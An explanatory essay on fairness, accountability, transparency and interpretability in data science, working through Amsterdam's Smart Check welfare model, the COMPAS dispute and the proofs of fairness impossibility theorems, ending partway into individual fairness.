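# Fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability in data science: the technical methods and their limits

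## The four goals and the claim about their limits

Public agencies, banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to investigate, lend to, hire or release. Four goals recur in guidance on these systems: fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability. Roughly, a system is fair if it does not wrong people because of the group they belong to, and accountable if somebody must answer for what it does. It is transparent if it is open to inspection, and interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its results.

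Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed many technical methods for these goals. The methods include formulas that compare how a model treats different groups, procedures for correcting the model, tools that explain single predictions, and audits, which are systematic checks of a system's behaviour or use. A common view in the field is that these methods are necessary but not sufficient, because people who make decisions with data also have an ethical and social responsibility that no method can fulfil for them.

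### One decision, step by step

Amsterdam's welfare office has to choose which benefit applications to investigate, and in 2023 the city piloted a model called Smart Check to help. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Before it was published, the city gave the newsroom its code and documents and ran the newsroom's tests on data that the city could not legally share.

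Amsterdam made its first choices before using any data. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them ending in rejection. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) that mathematical definitions of fairness take the goal, the population and the available actions as given. A court that can only detain or release defendants might do so at equal rates across groups, but those rates would not show whether it should have offered text-message reminders or help with childcare instead. In Amsterdam the action was an investigation, in which staff could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

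Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, so it had outcomes only for people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. Mitchell and colleagues note that lenders have the same problem, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. More than half of Amsterdam's training records were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

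That mark was the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. The label may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. In Rotterdam, the label "fraud" also covered unintentional breaches of the rules, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and if caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the label would contain that bias too. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) treats the label as the most critical measurement. A flaw in the label is bound to carry over into the predictions, while a flaw in one input may do little harm. This happens when arrests are used as the label for crime, or sales as the label for job performance.

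Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed so that people can see what drives its predictions. It had 15 inputs, including data on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. Gender and ethnicity were excluded, but the designers knew that some inputs might be proxies, variables that carry information about group membership without naming it. Deleting the sensitive column rarely solves this problem. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website gives almost no information about a person's gender, but many visits combined can identify it with high accuracy.

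The model gave each application a risk score, read as the estimated probability of the outcome, and flagged every application above 0.56. Choosing such a threshold involves a judgement about harm. If a needless investigation and a missed case are equally bad, and the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of one half minimises total harm. The worse a needless investigation is relative to a missed case, the higher the threshold should be. Amsterdam's scores were probably not accurate probabilities, given how many positive cases were in the training records, and Lighthouse Reports judged from the pilot's results that 0.56 had been too low.

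Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public catalogue, lists three human steps that followed a flag. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

Decisions can then become new records, which is why Barocas and colleagues draw the whole process as a loop. Policing is their clearest case. If a police force sends more officers to areas where a model predicts crime, the officers make more arrests there, and those arrests may enter the next round of training data.

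### Counting the outcomes

Once investigators have checked the applications, each applicant falls into one of four cells. The percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of Amsterdam's model imply the following numbers for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

| | Merited investigation | Did not merit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 354 true positives | 177 false positives | 531 |
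| **Not flagged** | 243 false negatives | 226 true negatives | 469 |
| **Total** | 597 | 403 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged the applicant, which is bad for them. Each of the usual rates is one number in this table divided by another. The last column gives the same rates for Dutch applicants.

| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
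| Base rate | Share of the group with the outcome | 597 / 1,000 | 60% | 47% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group flagged | 531 / 1,000 | 53% | 35% |
| True positive rate | Among people with the outcome, share flagged | 354 / 597 | 59% | 44% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, share flagged | 177 / 403 | 44% | 26% |
| Precision | Among people flagged, share with the outcome | 354 / 531 | 67% | 60% |
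| False discovery rate | Among people flagged, share without the outcome | 177 / 531 | 33% | 40% |

The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. Here it is about 1.5, so the model flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.5 times as often as Dutch ones.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count the 177 people whom the model wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who had done nothing wrong but were flagged anyway, which matters most to those applicants. It was 44 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch applicants. An official reviewing flagged files will want to know the false discovery rate, the share of those files that were flagged by mistake, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

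Three fairness criteria build on these numbers. *Equal selection rates* means that the model flags the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* requires true positive and false positive rates to match across groups. *Calibration within groups* applies to the scores, so that in each group, 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. When base rates differ between groups, these criteria conflict except in special cases. Amsterdam chose another measure, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged (18 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 14 percent of Dutch ones), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

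Every rate in the table except the selection rate depends on somebody's judgement of who merited investigation. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the 354 true positives were actually false positives, and nobody could tell from the table. Mitchell and colleagues mention such mismeasurement as one reason to compare only selection rates.

### How the goals differ

People use the four words differently. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, defines transparency as being open and clear to the end user about how an outcome came about, which includes much of what others call interpretability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, separates the two. In its definitions, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision,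 and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. Mitchell and colleagues use interpretability more narrowly, for models simple enough that people can follow them directly, such as a scorecard that adds up points. The narrow sense is more useful because it distinguishes an interpretable model from an opaque model with an explanation attached. One such explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. An attached explanation may or may not be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model behaves.

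The Rotterdam case shows that a model can be highly transparent and still hard to interpret. After long negotiations, the city gave Lighthouse Reports its source code, its list of variables and finally the trained model. Few public bodies have disclosed as much. But the model had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, and each tree used the answers to up to nine questions about a person to correct the errors of the trees before it. Nobody could understand the model just by reading it, so the journalists ran experiments to learn how it behaved.

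Amsterdam's model had 15 inputs and was designed to be inspected, yet it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones. Interpretability helps people find such problems but does not prevent them. NIST similarly says that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, though it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

Unlike the other three goals, accountability concerns people and institutions more than models. Wing defines it as determining and assigning responsibility for a machine's judgement, and illustrates the difficulty with a study that found Google showed ads for high-paying jobs to men more often than to women. The advertiser might have targeted men, Google might have programmed the difference, men might have clicked more, or rival advertisers might have outbid this one for women's attention. The disparity could be measured, but it was still unclear who was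 to blame. Public systems often have a similar split between the vendor who builds a model and the deployer who uses it on people, as in Rotterdam, where the city deployed a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped to build.

### Where the field came from

Much of this arithmetic is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by agencies that received federal money, and people soon asked whether aptitude tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, called a test biased if a single prediction line consistently overestimated or underestimated how members of some group would later perform. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of such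 bias.

Critics objected that this definition ignored how errors are distributed across groups with different base rates. One of them, Thorndike, wanted each group to have the same ratio of people selected to people who would succeed. In Amsterdam that ratio was 0.89 (531 to 597) for non-Dutch applicants and 0.74 for Dutch applicants. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick examined what researchers now call equal error rates.

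Then the work nearly stopped. The criteria contradicted one another, and there was no statistical way to choose between them. Linn, who had contributed one of the criteria, wrote in 1976 that values were implicit in the models and needed explicit treatment. Looking back in 2001, Cole concluded that "there were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness." The idea that technical methods are not enough is therefore about half a century old, and some of the first people to express it had helped develop those methods.

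Computer scientists returned to the subject in the 2010s. A White House review of big data in 2014 had raised the possibility that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. The organisers of a workshop that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, responded to the review. In their announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they asked what meaningful formal fairness properties might be, how to design classifiers that are expressive yet easy to interpret, and whether there were practical ways to test existing classifiers against a policy. The workshop, known as FAT/ML, ran annually and led to a separate conference, now called ACM FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018 with 17 peer-reviewed papers. The conference received a record 985 full submissions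 for its 2026 meeting, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

"Responsible data science" became a name for the wider agenda. Jagadish (2019), in *Responsible Data Science*, complained that almost all the technical work had gone into the algorithm that scores or classifies people, and argued for attention to every stage of the pipeline. Stoyanovich, in a university course also called *Responsible Data Science*, likewise called for considering the whole process, from acquiring data to sharing it.

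### The claim

Eynon and Gillani (2025), in *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology*, give a recent version of the claim for researchers who use computational methods in education. They note that much of the guidance on fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability is technical. They say researchers should know this guidance and apply it as appropriate, but should also read the four goals in "a broader ethical and moral sense" and take social responsibility for how they use these methods. The shorthand "necessary but insufficient" is a little stronger than this, because advice to apply a tool where appropriate does not imply that the tool is indispensable. Barocas and colleagues make a related point in their textbook's chapter *A broader view of discrimination*, where they argue that many kinds of intervention are possible and necessary,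 and that only a small fraction of them are technical fixes.

The shorthand conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether the methods are needed, what they leave undone, and whether wider responsibility provides what they lack.

The Amsterdam case is one good reason to think that at least some of the methods are needed. Nobody could have learned from a list of 15 innocuous inputs that the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others; that took counts by group. The city would have needed such counts even without the model, because its own comparison showed that caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men. This supports measurement, but whether a correction procedure improves decisions, or an explanation helps the person who reads it, has to be tested separately.

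The methods seem most likely to miss the choices made before the table exists. Eynon and Gillani give an example from their own research, an analysis of more than 800,000 parents' reviews of American schools. The team documented its data and model carefully, but it took parental school choice for granted and measured a school's quality by its pupils' progress in standardised tests. Some of these gaps may be temporary, since finding a better label is partly technical work. For the claim to hold, there must be gaps that no improvement in method could close, such as whether an agency should be investigating these people at all.

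Technical methods are insufficient, but that does not show that wider responsibility, in the form of ethics training, documentation, public participation or law, makes up the difference. Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script, which was a failure of responsibility rather than technique. Amsterdam carried out privacy and human-rights assessments, trained its staff and kept people in charge of every decision. Its corrected model still wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men in the pilot, and in November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project. This can be read as wider responsibility failing to produce a fair system, or as responsibility working, since the city measured the result and stopped.

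## Proofs about group fairness criteria

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 a newsroom and the company that sold the score examined the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was biased against Black people. Both had their arithmetic broadly right, and within a year several researchers had proved why both findings could be true.

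ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. The scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are the results for 6,150 Black and white defendants.

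| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

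In its *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor, Northpointe, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. As Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the company pointed to the last row of the table, where a flag means much the same for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both points on the same data, but also found that the groups' error rates differed at every cutoff between low and high risk.

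*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing mistake in ProPublica's data inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts the precision figures but barely changes the error rates, because each error rate is a share of people with the same outcome. Including too many reoffenders, for example, does not much alter the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The disparity that ProPublica reported therefore remains after the correction. The corrected data still measure reoffending by arrests rather than crimes.

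### Which people to compare

The two sides disagreed about which people to compare. The table below writes the three fairness criteria in symbols. P(flag | A) means the share of group A that a rule flags, and further conditions after the bar narrow the group.

| Criterion | People it compares | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Everyone | P(flag \| A) = P(flag \| B) |
| Equal error rates | People with the same outcome | P(flag \| outcome, A) = P(flag \| outcome, B), and the same for people without the outcome |
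| Calibration within groups | People with the same score | P(outcome \| score s, A) = P(outcome \| score s, B) = s, for every score s |

Each criterion has a plausible rationale. Equal selection rates suit decisions such as hiring and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to select similar proportions of each group. Chouldechova finds this criterion hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal error rates express the idea that people who behave alike should face the same chance of being flagged. Calibration makes a score mean the same thing for every group. If a score of 0.7 overstated the risk for one group, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with that score differently depending on their group.

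Northpointe relied on equal precision, which is related to calibration but not the same. Suppose a rule flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and the flagged people mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another. Even if the scores are calibrated in both groups, precision will be about 0.9 in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

All of these criteria compare averages over whole groups. Definitions based on similarity between individuals, causation or smaller subgroups raise different problems.

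### The conflict in two groups of 100

A rule can have equal error rates in two groups but different precision, which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. For example, suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A have the outcome, and 20 of the 100 people in group B do. In both groups, the rule flags 80 percent of the people with the outcome and 20 percent of the people without it. In group A it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so its precision is 0.8. In group B it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so its precision is 0.5. Precision is lower in group B because fewer people there have the outcome.

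Suppose the rule must now have a precision of 0.8 in both groups, while its true positive rate stays at 0.8. It still finds 16 people in group B, but it can wrongly flag only 4 others. The false positive rate in group B is then 4 out of 80, or 0.05, compared with 0.20 in group A.

| | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B | Equal precision: A | Equal precision: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 | 40 | 16 |
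| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Chouldechova derived an identity that shows why this happens with other numbers too. Let p be the base rate in a group of N people. The rule correctly flags N × p × (true positive rate) of them. Precision determines how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − precision) / precision. At a precision of 0.8, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

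false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends solely on the base rate.

The identity also separates the COMPAS disparity into three factors. On ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6. The score also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which contributes a factor of about 1.4, and its slightly higher precision for Black defendants lowers the ratio by about 15 percent. Some inequality was therefore unavoidable once precision was similar, but the base rates alone did not determine its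 size.

The argument leaves out one case, a rule that never flags anyone wrongly. Such a rule has a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, and it can also have the same true positive rate in every group. In the example, it might flag 40 people in group A and 16 in group B, all correctly. But then 10 of the 60 unflagged people in group A would have the outcome, against 4 of the 84 in group B, so an unflagged person would be more likely to have the outcome in group A.

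### Why no score can satisfy all the conditions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, worked with whole scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. Matching averages is less demanding than matching error rates at every threshold, so their proof that even these conditions conflict is a stronger result.

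The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, the same in both groups. If scores are calibrated, adding them up counts the people with the outcome. Ten people who score 0.7, for instance, have scores that sum to 7, and on average 7 of them have the outcome. So the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. That average is also a mixture of y, for the share p of people with the outcome, and x, for everyone else:

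py + (1 − p)x = p

For group A this gives 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5, so y = 1 − x. For group B it gives 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2. Substituting 1 − x for y leaves 0.6x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone without the outcome must score exactly 0 and everyone with it exactly 1, which means the score must predict perfectly.

The same result holds for any two different base rates. On a graph of x and y, each group's equation is a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and cross only at that point. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the conditions can also hold at other points. The easiest way to satisfy them is then to give everyone the base rate as their score, but such scores are useless for making decisions.

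Equal selection rates conflict with the other criteria too. If the scores are calibrated, they average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. If the error rates are equal, with a true positive rate of T and a false positive rate of F in both groups, the rule flags 0.5T + 0.5F of group A and 0.2T + 0.8F of group B. These shares are equal only if T = F, in which case the rule does no better than random selection. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove all of these conflicts together by showing that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three criteria.

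The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies however the scores are produced, so the same conflict arises whether a judge estimates probabilities by intuition or a computer calculates them. In the theorem's approximate version, a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

Better engineering cannot remove this limit unless it makes prediction perfect. The limit is good evidence that technical methods are not sufficient, since somebody has to choose between the criteria. But the theorem does not show whether the conflict in a given case is large or trivial.

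### Measuring the conflict

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a number on it. Their result covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group. They define two kinds of unfairness. *Miscalibration* is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. *Imbalance* is the difference between the groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. Each difference gets a weight, which is larger where there are more people and where the two groups are more evenly mixed. Then:

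weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × group difference

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The group difference is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. In the example, group A supplies 50 of the 70 people with the outcome and 50 of the 130 without it, so the group difference is 0.714 − 0.385 ≈ 0.33. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget because, for every score, it is divided between the two kinds of unfairness.

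Suppose all 200 people receive a score of 0.35, the share of them who have the outcome. There is no imbalance, since the scores are identical. But the chance of the outcome is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. This difference of 0.3 is weighted by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so miscalibration is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. On the other side of the equation, the mean squared error is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and multiplying it by 0.33 also gives 0.075.

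If everyone instead receives their own group's base rate as their score, the score becomes calibrated within groups, but members of group A score 0.3 higher than members of group B with the same outcome. The mean squared error falls to 0.205, and imbalance accounts for the entire budget of 0.068.

The same reasoning applies to flags if each flagged person's score is the share of all flagged people who have the outcome, and each unflagged person's score is the share of all unflagged people who have it.

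| What people receive | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same score, 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Their group's base rate | 0.205 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Flags with equal error rates | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Flags with equal precision | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flags are equally precise in both groups but still somewhat miscalibrated, because 20 percent of unflagged people in group A have the outcome, compared with 5 percent in group B.

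The total unfairness shrinks down the table as accuracy improves. Group and outcome are associated in this population, with a covariance of 0.075. The proof splits this covariance twice, by score to isolate miscalibration and by outcome to isolate imbalance. The remainder is the part of the association that the score reproduces by giving higher scores to people with the outcome. The total unfairness is therefore 0.075 × (1 − d), where d is the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it. A constant score has d = 0, so the total is the full 0.075. A perfect score has d = 1, so the total is zero. The groups' average scores still differ in that case, but everyone with the same outcome gets the same score. For a calibrated score, raising d is equivalent to lowering the mean squared error.

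A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing the other, and a correction that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin tried existing correction methods on COMPAS and three other datasets, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and most also lowered accuracy.

The name "total unfairness" overstates what this quantity measures. It is a net figure, so unfairness to group A in one place can cancel unfairness to group B in another. If base rates are equal, the total is zero, yet a score could still favour one group among people with the outcome and the other group among people without it. Because the sum is weighted, even gross mistreatment of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population hardly changes it. The identity is best read as a constraint on what designers can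 achieve, and the total is a poor target to minimise.

The best achievable accuracy may also differ between groups. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that any rule with equal average loss (the penalty for errors) across groups must have an overall loss at least as high as the lowest loss achievable in any one group. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Equalising the two would mean an error rate of at least 20 percent for everyone, and the extra errors in group A would help nobody in group B. A model that is too simple to capture the patterns in one group creates a similar problem, which a richer model could fix. Than also argues that learning from limited data makes disparity unavoidable, but the theorem shows only that the expected ratio of the groups' error rates is at least 1/4 in the worst case, which is consistent with a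 ratio of 1, or perfect equality.

### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, even if the model satisfies every criterion on the list exactly. As long as the two groups' data differ in any way, the model will fail some further criterion. Checking many criteria and tolerating a few failures therefore does not avoid the need to choose between them. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

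In this framework, a criterion is met if the average of some quantity is the same in each group. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for a flagged person and 0 for anyone else. For example, suppose people can earn only £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000. Group A is spread evenly over the three incomes, while half of group B earns the lowest and half the highest. Average income is £20,000 in both groups, so a criterion that compares average incomes is met. A criterion that compares the share of people earning £20,000 is not, because that share is a third in group A and zero in group B. Groups that meet both criteria must have the same income distribution, since the three shares add up to one and only two can vary freely. With a fourth income level, two criteria would no longer be enough to guarantee this, and if the data can take infinitely many values, no finite number of criteria is enough.

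The general proof represents each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, built so that different distributions always land on different points. An arrow from one group's point to the other's then captures every difference between them. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in this space and measures how far the arrow extends in that direction, so it passes only if the arrow is perpendicular to that direction. Even if the arrow is perpendicular to every direction on the checklist, it still has some length because the groups differ. The arrow's own direction therefore corresponds to a criterion that is not on the checklist and that fails.

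This result is mathematically close to the fact that a finite set of averages does not determine a distribution. It becomes a theorem about fairness only if every difference between the groups' data counts as a potential unfairness, which is a very strong standard. The criterion that fails might be one that nobody cares about, such as one violated by a slight difference in how ages are spread around the same average. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether the difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

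The result has other limits. If only a few quantities matter, checking those is enough. An infinite checklist can also work. For instance, equal selection rates at every possible threshold guarantee that the two groups have the same distribution of scores. But certifying any two of the three criteria this way brings back the conflict between them. The difference that a checklist misses also tends to shrink as the list grows. On the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure with only two criteria on the list, although these were mathematically optimal for that data and a regulator would be unlikely to write them down.

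Checklists can still be useful, but the theorem shows that passing every fairness test means only that a model met the chosen criteria, and someone has to justify that choice.

### Ways around the theorems

The impossibility theorems assume exact equality, yes-or-no outcomes and base rates that stay put. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a small margin of error is acceptable, many models can have nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates at once, even when base rates differ moderately. This can happen in the running example if the rule is accurate enough, for example, if it flags 43 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 19 in group B, 17 of them correctly.

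| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 6% | 2.5% | 3.5 points |
| Precision | 93% | 89% | 4 points |

Every difference between the groups is within five percentage points, even though their base rates are 50 and 20 percent. But this rule makes only 18 mistakes about 200 people. The earlier rule with equal error rates made 40, and its precision differed by 30 points between the groups. This approximate result is consistent with the accounting identity, since a more accurate model leaves less room for unfairness between the groups.

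The margin also hides the fact that a person without the outcome is 2.4 times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Than objects to measuring fairness by subtraction because a small difference can still be a large ratio when errors are rare. But ratios can exaggerate inequality when both rates are close to zero. Choosing a margin, and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio, is another judgement about what kind of inequality is tolerable.

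Designers can also impose different criteria at different stages. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), cited by Elzayn and Goldin, showed that a score can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity because precision will still differ between the groups. An agency might accept that difference if officials see the calibrated scores and the people affected care mainly about the error rates.

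The fairness criteria can all hold in more cases when the outcome is not yes-or-no. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as a debt in thousands of pounds. The model's only input is whether the debt is above or below one half, and it predicts 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly. Group A makes up 90 percent of the people above one half and 10 percent of the people below it, so the average debt is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The predictions are still calibrated within each group, and two people with the same debt always receive the same prediction. All the criteria therefore hold, even though the groups differ and the model is far from perfect.

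The example works because the one fact that the model uses accounts for the whole difference between the groups. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns under two conditions. One is that group A's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome. The other is that the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The example violates the second condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the debt crosses one half. If the agency wants to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person owes more than 0.7, the original theorem applies again. This exception seems useful for predicting amounts, but much less useful for bail or fraud investigations.

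Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an algorithm will later judge them. Complying has a cost that varies from person to person, and it raises the probability of a favourable decision by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, where "positive" now means that the algorithm judges someone compliant. People comply if this increase, multiplied by what the favourable decision is worth to them, is at least their cost.

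An institution can then equalise the error rates, adding randomness to its decisions where necessary. Next, it can adjust the rewards or penalties attached to those decisions until both groups comply equally often. Once these base rates are equal, equal error rates imply equal precision, so the two criteria no longer conflict.

The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Suppose compliance costs one unit more on average in group B than in group A, with the same spread, and complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 0.6. For both groups to comply equally often, a favourable decision must be worth 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 units, more to members of group B. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever costs are systematically higher in one group. In some other cases equal stakes can work, though sometimes only by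 discouraging compliance.

Unequal consequences can be acceptable, as in Penn and Patty's examples of means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. A fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend. Their model applies only where people can still change their behaviour in response to the rule, so it suits tax compliance and benefit claims but not medical diagnoses or past criminal records.

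### Which error matters more

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and the proofs do not support recommending one. Which error is more serious depends on what a flag leads to, as Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing helps to show. Suppose that a flag adds 12 months to a sentence. The false positive rates in ProPublica's data differ by 21 percentage points, so Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If the flag instead led to help with staying out of trouble, as some risk scores are meant to do, the same error rates would mean that Black defendants more often received support they did not need. The more serious error would then be failing to flag people who needed help, which was more common among white defendants.

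Estimates of how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to flag someone needlessly also vary, from 2.6 times to more than 15 times in the figures Chouldechova cites. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that the choice of fairness criterion depends on the setting, so courts might put equal error rates first while employers might care more about selecting the same proportion of each group. Their view is reasonable, but it does not follow from their theorem.

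Suppose an agency already applies the rule with equal precision to the two groups of 100, wrongly flagging 10 people in group A and 4 in group B. It could equalise the error rates by wrongly flagging 12 more people in group B, which would benefit nobody in group A. It could raise the threshold for group A, which would spare some of the 10 but miss some of the 40 people it now flags correctly. Or it could leave the inequality in place and explain to the people in group A why they face four times the risk of a needless investigation. To choose, the agency has to know how an investigation affects someone who has done nothing wrong, how much harm a missed case does, and who bears that harm.

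## Fairness defined by similar individuals, causes and subgroups

An agency can satisfy every group criterion exactly and still treat some people badly. In this example it investigates 100 of 200 people.

| People investigated | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| **Group B** | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| **Total** | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

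Groups A and B have the same selection rate, and so do men and women. If half the people in each combination of group and sex merit investigation and the agency picks at random within each combination, error rates and precision also match on average. Yet men in group A and women in group B are four times as likely to be investigated as everyone else.

Equal rates can also hide a bad choice of individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. A malicious firm could deliberately pick weak candidates to justify hiring no one from that group.

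Some researchers have responded by comparing individuals instead of groups. Others ask whether group membership caused a decision, or check far more groups than the usual two or three.

### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a rule should treat similar people similarly, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Their condition applies to every pair of people x and y:

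D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

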